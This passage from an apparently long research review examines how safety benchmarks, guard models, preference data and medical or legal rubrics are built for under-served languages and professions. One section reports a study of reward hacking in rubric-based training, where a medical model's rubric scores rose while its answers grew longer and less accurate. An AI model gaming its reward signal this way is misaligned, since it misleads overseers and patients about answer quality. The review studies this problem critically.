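4. A model scored the translations, and the team discarded any that scored too low. To set the cut-off, four volunteers, one each for Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, checked 20 examples apiece.

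The final test has 2,307 conversations in ten languages, from 435 in Swahili down to 39 in Nyanja. A guard model has to decide whether the chatbot broke the rules. Its score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of flagged conversations that really break a rule, with recall R, the share of rule-breaking conversations that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table shows F1 scores as percentages for all eight guard models and for DeepSeek 3.1, which performed best among seven general-purpose models when everything was in an African language.

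| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
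| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Every guard model except PolyGuard did worse in other languages than in English. DynaGuard and the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard can apply whatever rules a user gives them. The other five use fixed lists of harms, which probably explains some of their low scores even in English. A conversation can break a rule about Nigerian health advice without matching anything on those lists.

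Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that English tests overestimate how safe these systems are elsewhere, and the table supports that conclusion. It is weaker evidence about culture. The English column covers the same African situations as the other two, and the best models scored above 97 on it. These models were given the local rules and applied them well, so the lower scores in the other columns come from the languages or the translations. The team checked the English rules for format but doesn't report asking the experts whether they agreed with the rules. A high score therefore shows that a model can enforce GPT-5's version of what suits Malawi or Ghana.

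### Prompts from a model, labels from people

*AfriGuard* instead had a model write the prompts and people judge them. Grok 3 wrote scenarios for each country, then two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. Three native speakers per language rated whether the scenarios were realistic and true to the culture, and labelled every prompt safe or unsafe. Reviewers also corrected the machine translations. The researchers chose Grok 3 because other models often refused to write about sensitive subjects or knew too little about recent events in the countries. Using a model also meant that fewer people had to write hateful or dangerous requests.

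The result is about 2,000 labelled prompts in each of ten languages, many more than a small team could have written by hand. Nearly half of the guard models tested had F1 scores of 53% or lower in the African languages. Naming the type of harm was harder, and no model reached 60%.

The project also gives some of the best evidence for synthetic training data. The team extended the dataset to 40 countries without human labelling and trained a 270-million-parameter classifier on the larger version. On the prompts that people had labelled, it did about as well as ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model more than 30 times its size. But the training and test prompts came from much the same procedure, so the classifier may have learned how a model phrases a dangerous request. Testing it on requests that Hausa or Wolof speakers typed themselves would show how much of the gain is real.

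### Translated, adapted and locally written prompts

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of harmful prompts in seven African languages to find out what translation leaves out. For the first set, translators corrected machine translations of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, an English benchmark. For the second, native speakers moved the same requests to African settings. For example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became one about how schools cheat in Uganda's national exams. For the third, writers in Nigeria who hadn't seen JailbreakBench wrote 343 new prompts in English. Native speakers of each language then translated these and changed the places and institutions to suit.

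The table shows how often five of the models gave a harmful answer in English and, on average, across the seven African languages.

| Model | Original benchmark | Adapted prompts | Locally written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0% / 15.0% | 23.0% / 28.1% | 23.6% / 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% / 2.9% | 7.0% / 11.4% | 9.3% / 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% / 32.1% | 17.0% / 37.7% | 22.7% / 29.7% |
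| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% / 4.4% | 11.0% / 7.9% | 19.8% / 12.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% / 19.3% | 12.0% / 20.3% | 22.2% / 19.8% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made only by translation systematically underestimate the risk. This is true for most models, but the underestimate is at least as large in English as in the African languages. DeepSeek's rate of harmful answers in English rose from zero on JailbreakBench to 22% on the locally written prompts, while its rate in the African languages hardly changed. On the locally written prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 was less safe in English than in the African languages. One likely explanation is that JailbreakBench is public, so developers have had years to train their models on similar prompts, mostly in English. If so, new prompts of any kind would reveal weaknesses that the old ones no longer do.

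The new prompts were also designed to be harder. The team discarded those that GPT-5.2 easily refused, and the adapted prompts contain more detail than the originals. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. It agreed with the majority of three native speakers only 65% of the time, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

Varying language and setting one at a time separates their effects more cleanly. Lee and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 670 of their security tasks, in English and Korean, each with an American and a Korean setting. The request stayed the same, but Groom Lake, an American military site, became the Anheung Test Site in Korea. The effect of the Korean setting varied by model. In some, it partly offset the drop in harmful answers that came from writing in Korean.

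Two other Korean benchmarks had found that local prompts drew more harmful answers than generic ones. Lee and colleagues think one reason is that one of these benchmarks, which also used images, contained new questions about sensitive parts of Korean history and society, whereas their test only replaced names and places. Replacing an American base with a Korean one in a request to attack it doesn't change the type of harm being tested. Such changes make a test more realistic, but they won't uncover harms that the original test's writers hadn't thought of.

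### How many harms are local

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) give a rough estimate of the share of harms that outsiders would miss. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each one global or local, a distinction that Lucas and colleagues also make. In one prompt labelled global, the writer asks how many laundry capsules it would take to kill oneself. In a Filipino prompt labelled local, the writer asks why the Badjao should not be educated. To recognise the harm, a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom Philippine schools have long left out.

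Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% concerned local harms. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, and it was 42% in English, so local harms are common among English speakers too. These shares depend on what the writers thought of and how they understood the labels. Even so, a test made by translating another country's prompts could easily miss a third of the prompts local people would have written.

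The team then made training data by taking 50 global and 50 local examples of these prompts in each language and having the model Command R+ write variations. Two models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. Training on the local harms alone cut harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, which was 11.6 points more than training on the global harms. Training on global harms also reduced harmful answers to local prompts, but by less.

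If this result holds more widely, a community should spend its time describing harms that only its members know about, because a model trained on those examples will also learn to refuse requests involving more widely known harms. But people supplied only the questions. GPT-4 chose the better answers and also judged whether training had worked, so the experiment can't show whether Hindi or Arabic speakers would have preferred those answers. It also didn't include Filipino or Serbian.

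### Real comments with labels from models

Singapore's government technology agency used local text but automated the labelling. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that filters harmful text in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and, less reliably, Tamil. Most of its 26,207 training examples are comments from Singaporean forums. Six people and six language models labelled a sample, and the team then used the three models that agreed most with the people to label the rest.

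The classifier had an average F1 of 80.3% when trained on local comments alone, 45.3% when trained on public English datasets alone, and 81.5% when trained on both. Most of the tests were Singaporean, which favours the local comments, but 35 points is a very large difference. The agency has deployed the classifier across government systems.

Tan and colleagues also tried translating the comments into Malay and Tamil with GPT-4o-mini. Adding the translations to the training data made the classifier worse, so the team left them out. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that GPT-4o-mini had softened insults or missed their context. Without the translations, the classifier still scored at least 78% in both Chinese and Malay on a local benchmark, although almost none of its training text was entirely in either language. It scored only 67% in Tamil.

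This seems to contradict CultureGuard, where plain machine translation produced nearly all of the improvement. The results may differ because CultureGuard's source data is in standard English, while a Singlish comment may mix English, Malay and Chinese slang in one line. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that dialect and mixed-language text are especially likely to change meaning in translation, and that translation software can add toxic content as well as hide it.

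### Translating into English before classifying

Translation works better into English than out of it. A platform moderating Turkish comments can translate each one into English and run an English classifier on the result. The translator only has to preserve enough of an insult for the classifier to detect it, without having to produce a convincing insult in Turkish.

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared translating text before classifying it with classifying the original text in 17 languages. People wrote and labelled all the text. For 16 of the languages, the classifiers used on the original text had been trained on some other kind of data, as is usual when a language has no suitable dataset. Translating first did better in 13 of those 16. This comparison favoured translation, because it used the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, and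 translation offers more combinations to pick from. When both approaches used the same classifier, translating first still did better in 12.

However, when a language had a classifier trained on text from the same source as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages. A community that can label a few thousand of its own posts will therefore often do better with its own classifier than with translation.

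Translation also helped most in languages that already had plenty of web text and good translation software. Bell and colleagues warn that relying on it could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. Lemofouet and colleagues overstate the study's findings when they say it shows that translation always wins for most low-resource languages. No language in the study had less web text than Amharic, which had about 280,000 documents in a large web collection. Kannada, the next smallest, had 2.3 million.

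A safety-trained model can also refuse to translate the messages a moderator most needs to read, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the experiments. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, but classification improved mainly in the better-resourced ones.

All these tests used text that native speakers had already labelled as toxic. English classifiers will catch threats and common insults in translation, but an insult such as "banana" looks harmless even when it is translated correctly.

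### People can't choose an answer they never see

Preferences about values are harder to record than judgements about harmful text. Harmful text exists before anyone labels it, whereas people expressing a preference usually choose between answers that a model has written. If those answers all express much the same values, the choice reveals little about the person.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose a favourite from four answers to each. One answer was always the default from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had edited the other three so that one was balanced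 and two took opposite sides on a question of values. Professional translators translated everything into the participants' languages.

The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression, which stresses individual freedom. Answers scored 0 at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 if balanced and 1 at the secular or self-expression end. Each person's score on a scale was the average for the answers they chose. In every country, scores centred on the middle but spread widely, with many people towards each of the four combinations of ends.

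The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, 20 times each. A GPT-4o judge, which had been right 80% to 91% of the time on the hand-edited answers, placed the responses on the two scales. In English, almost all of every model's responses fell in the secular and self-expression corner.

The models matched 41% of people's preferences, in the following sense. Let x be a score on the secular scale and y a score on the self-expression scale. The match is the share of people i, out of N, who score at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring of the models m:

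$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{N} \, \Big| \big\{\, i : x_i \ge \min_m x_m \ \text{ and } \ y_i \ge \min_m y_m \,\big\} \Big|$$

This is a generous measure, since someone far more secular than any model still counts as a match. The other 59% of people were more traditional than all 21 models, more concerned with security, or both. The figure is for the models' answers in English. The models leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

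Preference datasets have the same lean because developers usually draw the candidate answers independently from one or more models. A religious person who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss might want a reply that draws on faith. If all four candidates offer secular advice, the dataset will record only which of them the person preferred. Across the 60 requests and 21 models, 15% of four-candidate sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival answer.

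Drawing more candidates is an inefficient solution. If each answer has probability p of being traditional, the chance that a set of n contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With four answers and a result of 15%, p is about 4%. To raise the chance to 60%, a person would have to read about 23 answers to every question. Both figures assume that p is the same for every question, which it won't be. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly, didn't reliably help either, because answers can use different words but express the same values.

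To solve this, the researchers had one model write all four answers together and instructed it to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction didn't specify any particular values, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

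### Testing the idea on PRISM

The team then tested whether wider choices make values easier to learn, using prompts from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), an earlier attempt to broaden whose preferences count. Its creators recruited 1,500 English speakers from many countries, including representative samples from Britain and the United States. Participants talked to chatbots about values and controversies, and each rating was linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Although the participants were diverse, the 21 models that wrote the answers behaved much alike.

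The team paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of answers: PRISM's original answers, answers drawn independently from a single Llama model, and four deliberately different answers from that same model. GPT-4o simulated someone who always preferred, for instance, the more traditional answer. The team trained models on these choices by four methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and measured how often each trained model's answers were closer to the target value than the original model's.

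The fine-tuned models did little better than chance with independently drawn answers, even when those answers came from 21 different models, but they won about 70% to 90% of the time with the deliberately different answers. The method helped even with secular and self-expression values, which the models' answers already tended to reflect.

GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for people here, because the experiment tested whether the candidate answers vary enough for a preference to show up. The experiment doesn't establish that a model can learn what real traditional voters in Brazil want. Llama wrote the "traditional" answers, and they may reflect an outsider's idea of tradition.

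The researchers used the method to build a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons. The choices came from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, a separate group from the 15,000 people surveyed. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data shows where they disagreed, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

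All five languages in the dataset are among the world's largest. The method could in principle serve a smaller group, but it needs a model that can write good answers in the group's language from several points of view. The researchers argue that models have already learned about a wide range of values but don't express them by default. That is plausible for Catholic Brazil, but much less so for the Badjao. If a model hasn't learned a view that people in the group hold, someone from the group has to write the missing answer.

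### What a questionnaire can't predict

A developer could use existing surveys of values, which cover most countries, to infer what people want from a chatbot. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* with a new dataset, Re³Culture. They recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 in each country.

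Participants filled in two standard questionnaires about abstract values. They then picked concrete situations that they considered realistic, important and distinctive to their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each one, and wrote the answer they thought right. They did this separately for their own views and for what they believed their community expects. The dataset covers more than 6,000 such questions.

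The questionnaires barely predicted the rankings. When a person had ranked two values in a concrete situation, their questionnaire put the two in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. Participants put more weight on conformity than on self-direction in questions about law and justice, but about three times as much weight on self-direction as on conformity in questions about how to live their own lives.

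The true link may be somewhat stronger than 53% suggests, because a language model converted participants' own descriptions of their values into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes would push the figure towards chance. But the result is still a warning for projects such as LKValues, which asked 205 people which values they endorse and had a model work out how those values apply.

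Recorded preferences may also reveal little about people's values. Yao and colleagues used a classifier to analyse comments that PRISM participants left about conversations on values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments gave agreement with the answer's values as a reason for the choice, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. People rarely mentioned values even when the chosen and rejected answers expressed very different ones. The 11.4% figure is probably too low because people don't always state their reasons, but a model trained on such choices will learn a good deal about helpfulness and perhaps not much about values. The written explanations in Community Alignment could help researchers separate the two.

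Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared mainly about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public order. They might disagree if a true report threatened to cause unrest.

### Simulated members of a culture

A developer with no access to a community could instruct a model to answer as one of its members and collect as many judgements as needed. Yao and colleagues compared such simulated answers with those of their human participants. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to people's, and adding details such as age or region brought them closer still. But random subsets of the participants resembled the full group much more closely than any simulation did.

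The simulated people also varied less by age, region and ethnic group than the real participants did. Among the real participants, groups within a culture differed nearly as much as the cultures themselves. The simulations matched adults under 45 better than older people and, in Singapore, matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

They also came closer to what participants thought their community expected than to the participants' own beliefs. That fits the models' training, since books and websites describe a culture's reputation more often than its members' private opinions. A simulated panel would therefore tend to confirm the stereotype of a group, especially for minorities within it, whose views are hardest to find in print.

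All four countries have enormous amounts of text online. Simulations of a small culture would probably be worse, although the study didn't test one.

### Where a substitute is good enough

The datasets replaced different parts of the human judgement, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

| Dataset | Questions | Answers | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullahi and colleagues | Experts, then models | Models | Set in advance |
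| *AfriGuard* | A model | A model | Native speakers, on the questions |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Native speakers, then a model | Models | GPT-4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Forum users | None | Models checked against people |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Researchers and annotators | A model | Annotators |
| Yao and colleagues | Earlier datasets and models, chosen by participants | Participants | Participants |

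For protections that communities share, translated judgements are usually good enough to train on, because the verdict stays the same and the translation only has to preserve the request. Models can also generate more examples cheaply, provided speakers of the language check a sample. If a language has good translation software but no abuse classifier, translating text into English is a sensible first choice for filtering ordinary abuse.

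Model labels are safe to use only after someone has compared them with people's labels in the same language. Tan and colleagues made this comparison before they automated anything. GPT-4.1 disagreed with Amharic speakers 43% of the time, which is too often for it to be used to label Amharic.

Learning local norms requires people to raise the questions and judge the answers. A model can help by offering different answers for them to judge. Simulated people are fine for checking whether a training method works, but there is no good evidence that their judgements reflect what a community wants.

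None of these studies establishes how much worse a model becomes when its preference data comes from a substitute. To find out, researchers could take one language, such as Hausa, and build four sets of preference pairs on the same subjects. The first would use translated English pairs with their English verdicts. The second would use questions from Hausa speakers with verdicts from a model, the third would use the same questions with verdicts from simulated Hausa speakers, and the fourth would use verdicts from real Hausa speakers. The researchers would train the same base model on each set, then ask Hausa speakers who had not contributed to the training data to compare the resulting models' answers without knowing which model produced each one.

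The comparison would need to report shared harms and local norms separately, because an average could hide a failure on local norms. It wouldn't have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one model 55% of the time instead of 50%, the number of comparisons required is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 784$$

As before, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. More judgements would be needed if each person judged many pairs, since one person's choices tend to resemble one another.

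Supporters of synthetic data could fairly object to giving every method the same number of pairs, because synthetic pairs cost much less. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with the same budget for each method, which might buy a hundred simulated judgements for every real one. If, on local questions, Hausa speakers still preferred the model trained on real judgements, developers would have a good reason to pay for them.

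## Professions with few qualified judges

Doctors and lawyers have a different problem from Hausa speakers. Their professions write norms down in guidelines, codes and case law, often in languages that models handle well, and pretraining data probably includes many of these texts. But few people can tell whether an answer follows the norms, and those who can are expensive to hire and disagree on hard cases. This shortage of judges would matter much less if developers could turn the written norms directly into training data.

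### What doctors wrote for HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to write down what doctors want from a chatbot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped to build it. Together they cover 49 languages and 26 medical specialties. Each of the 5,000 conversations has a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the answer. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, about 185 per physician. A model checks the answer against each criterion in its rubric, and the score is the share of the available points the answer earns.

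A later version, HealthBench Professional, tests tasks that clinicians might give a chatbot. OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 clinician conversations across 50 countries (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, in *MDIA*). A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

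Doctors did surprisingly badly on a test that doctors wrote. One likely reason is that a doctor who writes three correct sentences will miss many criteria that a two-page answer meets. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than answers written by physicians. OpenAI ran both comparisons on its own models, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

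Few professions could pay for anything similar. Physicians have now reviewed more than 700,000 model answers for OpenAI.

### How well experts agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. Most answers had two graders for each criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This low rate partly reflects how often the physicians said yes, which was 77% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random that often would disagree in about 35% of cases.

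Replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation came from the individual cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while uncertainty in the medicine itself made no difference. Developers can supply missing context, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

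Experts can disagree widely on mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model answers on eight broad factors. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means perfect consistency, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Averaging their ratings might therefore favor an answer that none of them wanted.

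*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on the same subject. Six clinicians used a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement, and a model judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. Most of the items concern things a reader can point to in the text, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts.

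The form probably explains much of the difference, but some of it may be because the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received training and feedback on their consistency. Clinicians can also give the same answers on a form while disagreeing about the norm itself. A psychiatrist who thinks a direct question may drive someone away will still tick "no" if the chatbot didn't ask one.

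### From a guideline to a training score

To train on a norm, a developer has to turn it into something a model can check. Suppose the norm is that a clinician who suspects someone is suicidal should ask about it directly. For this norm, the rubric that Bentley and colleagues used, based partly on clinical guidelines, has an item on whether the chatbot asks at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts.

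Developers should record where each item comes from. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every medical criterion to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar document, and records details such as its version, region and target population. A doctor can then see why an answer lost points, and someone can revise the item when the guideline changes. *GAPS* (2025), which generates rubrics from guidelines, criticises HealthBench for having no such links.

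Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a formula for turning the items into a training score:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For a prompt x and answer y, c_j is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the item's weight. The weight is 1.0 for essential items, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional ones. The table applies these weights to three made-up answers to a user who may be suicidal.

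| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicidal thoughts | 1.0 | yes | no | yes |
| Gives specific crisis resources | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Is warm and collaborative | 0.7 | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids harmful content, such as suicide methods | 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **0.81** | **0.72** | **0.75** |

Training compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The average here is 0.76, so training would favour A. But it would discourage B more than C, even though C contains harmful content, because C's good points make up for its worst flaw.

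Bentley and colleagues avoid this by rating each dimension of safety according to its most serious failure. A developer could similarly give no reward to an answer that fails an important enough item.

### What training on rubrics achieves

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric versions below, a model judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This worked slightly better than adding up scores for the individual items.

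| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Doctor-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as rubrics written by doctors, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. The reference answers took the place of an expert, so a profession would still have to supply some expertise, though it might only need to write answers rather than long lists of criteria. In a related experiment, using the same short list of general criteria for every prompt worked less well because the list missed what mattered in each case.

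*ConRub-Med* (2026) later reported a larger gain, a 32.68-point increase in a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's hard questions, to 38.98. Two experts considered 99.3% of the paper's criteria clinically relevant.

But such scores can rise while the answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three leading models to compare a medical model's answers from before and after rubric training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, relevant and accurate.

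The rubrics may be part of the cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. These rubrics came from an automated collection, but HealthBench's criteria also favor inclusion, which gets 76% of the weight.

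*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in medicine, where the trained model wrote four times as much as before. But in everyday dialogue and writing, the judges preferred the trained model. The judges in both papers were models, so the results don't show that doctors would prefer the untrained models. A blind comparison by a few dozen doctors would be a better check than another benchmark score, and much cheaper than writing thousands of rubrics.

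### Principles that doctors agreed on

The most useful experiment on whether written norms can replace comparisons is *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team took 7,034 medical questions from public preference datasets, each with two answers, and then:

1. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair. They were unanimous 55.2% of the time, and otherwise the majority decided.
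2. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric that fitted the majority's choice.
3. One physician suggested revisions and another checked them. They agreed on about three quarters of the rubrics in the first round.
4. The team grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. These are organised by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task.

For a new question, GPT-5.1 selects the relevant principles and writes a rubric from them. Under one principle, the model should respond to cases that need a physical examination by stating its limits, avoiding a firm diagnosis and suggesting a low-risk next step.

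The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each kind of rubric. The last column shows safety and ethics scores from a separate medical benchmark.

| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by doctors | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
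| Rubrics from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Rubrics from the 119 principles worked as well as rubrics that doctors had revised one at a time, and the principles could cover new questions without taking more of doctors' time. *Health-SCORE* (2026) similarly condenses doctors' criteria into general ones and selects those that suit each question.

Lyu and colleagues say that the doctors' revisions made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety score fell from 85.3 to 81.7. The overall HealthBench score was about 4 points higher with the revisions than with the drafts.

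The experiment shows that a profession can make a limited number of comparisons and reuse what it learns from them. The written norms still depended on comparisons, since even GPT-5.1's drafts started from the physicians' choices, and the principles came from rubrics based on those choices.

The exercise took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173. The pay was $24 an hour, far below what doctors earn in many countries. Each question took about five minutes and cost about $2, including three comparisons and at least two readings of the rubric. At that speed, the physicians were probably catching obvious mistakes more than weighing difficult cases.

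### Reasoning from worked cases

Lawyers often reason from earlier cases, partly because a general rule can't anticipate every situation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an argument for aligning models the same way: people can often agree about a particular case even when they can't agree on a principle or on what it means.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how to build a collection of cases. They gathered 33 legal questions, many of them from Reddit, and discussed them with 20 legal experts in six workshops. In one question, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy. The experts said a suitable answer would depend on, among other things, where the company operates and whether children play its games. GPT-4 then wrote variations of the case that changed these details.

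In the last step, members of the public would judge five kinds of response to each case, ranging from refusing to answer to giving specific legal information. A model could look up similar cases before answering a new question. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how a person or a model could do this by searching past cases, choosing precedents and using them to decide the new case.

Because a collection of cases isn't trained into a model, it can work with different models, and a profession can correct a bad precedent without retraining. But Feng and colleagues propose a process without testing whether it improves a model's advice. Legal rubrics currently offer a more developed test. *PRBench* (2025) has over 1,100 expert-written tasks in law and finance, with more than 19,000 criteria, and found that models often reach conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Researchers could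 use those tasks to test whether giving a model relevant precedents improves its performance.

### Wikipedia editors judge their own material

Wikipedia's editors don't need a licence, but they have written policies, experience in applying them and little spare time. They use AI models to find damaging edits among the many made each day. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets editors judge edits during their usual patrols. Each editor labels an edit alone and says if their confidence is low. Editors can then discuss the edit on Wikipedia and settle on a shared label, while the individual labels stay on record.

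Twelve editors labelled 757 edits. The tool distinguishes edits that people are unsure about from those they confidently disagree about. In one such disagreement, an editor had split a link in two. Some participants said this broke the style guide, while others thought it made the text easier to read and noted that the guide isn't strictly binding. A comparison of two answers would have recorded only which side prevailed.

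Kuo and colleagues also checked whether discussion improved the labels. On 33 of 90 edits, the shared labels differed from those that an older system had collected from editors working alone. Five other editors, who didn't know either set of labels, discussed the 33 edits and agreed with the shared labels more often.

Wikipedia's developers had reported that a newer model, which learned from past decisions to undo edits, was better than an older one in almost all scenarios. On the new labels from editors, however, the older model did better, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. People undo edits for many reasons. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an edit that repaired damage, and the newer model flagged the repair.

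With only 12 editors and a five-point gap, the ranking could change again. The older model had also learned from editors' explicit labels, which may have given it an advantage on this test. Still, hospitals and law firms could borrow the method by having staff judge a chatbot's drafts as they use them. Unlike Wikipedia, whose edits are public, they would need to protect their patients' and clients' privacy.

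### When the language is under-served too

HealthBench's 262 doctors cover 49 languages and 26 specialties, or 1,274 possible combinations of language and specialty. Even if each doctor covered two combinations, at least 750 would have no doctor. A project that needs a Yoruba-speaking kidney specialist may find only a handful, all busy treating patients.

A community with few doctors cannot simply translate HealthBench. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) describes a critique by Kenyan researchers, who objected that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases, makes Western clinical assumptions and relies on expert opinion over stronger evidence. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines from Kenya, South Africa and the World Health Organization, but ran no evaluation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) is a local benchmark with 2,500 cases and 75,000 criteria fitted to Chinese practice,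 but Chinese is a well-served language and a vast number of doctors speak it.

Rubrics could help smaller languages by dividing the work between people who know the medicine and people who know the language. Cruz and Rey-Blanco mention a request to translate advice to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever. Loperamide can be dangerous when diarrhoea comes with a fever, so the translation needs a warning. A pharmacist who can't read Swahili wouldn't notice the warning was missing, and a Swahili speaker without medical training might not know it should be there. But once a pharmacist has written "warns against loperamide with a fever" as a rubric item, any careful Swahili reader can check it.

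People should do this checking until someone has tested a model judge in the language, because GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench responses, has proved unreliable in Amharic.

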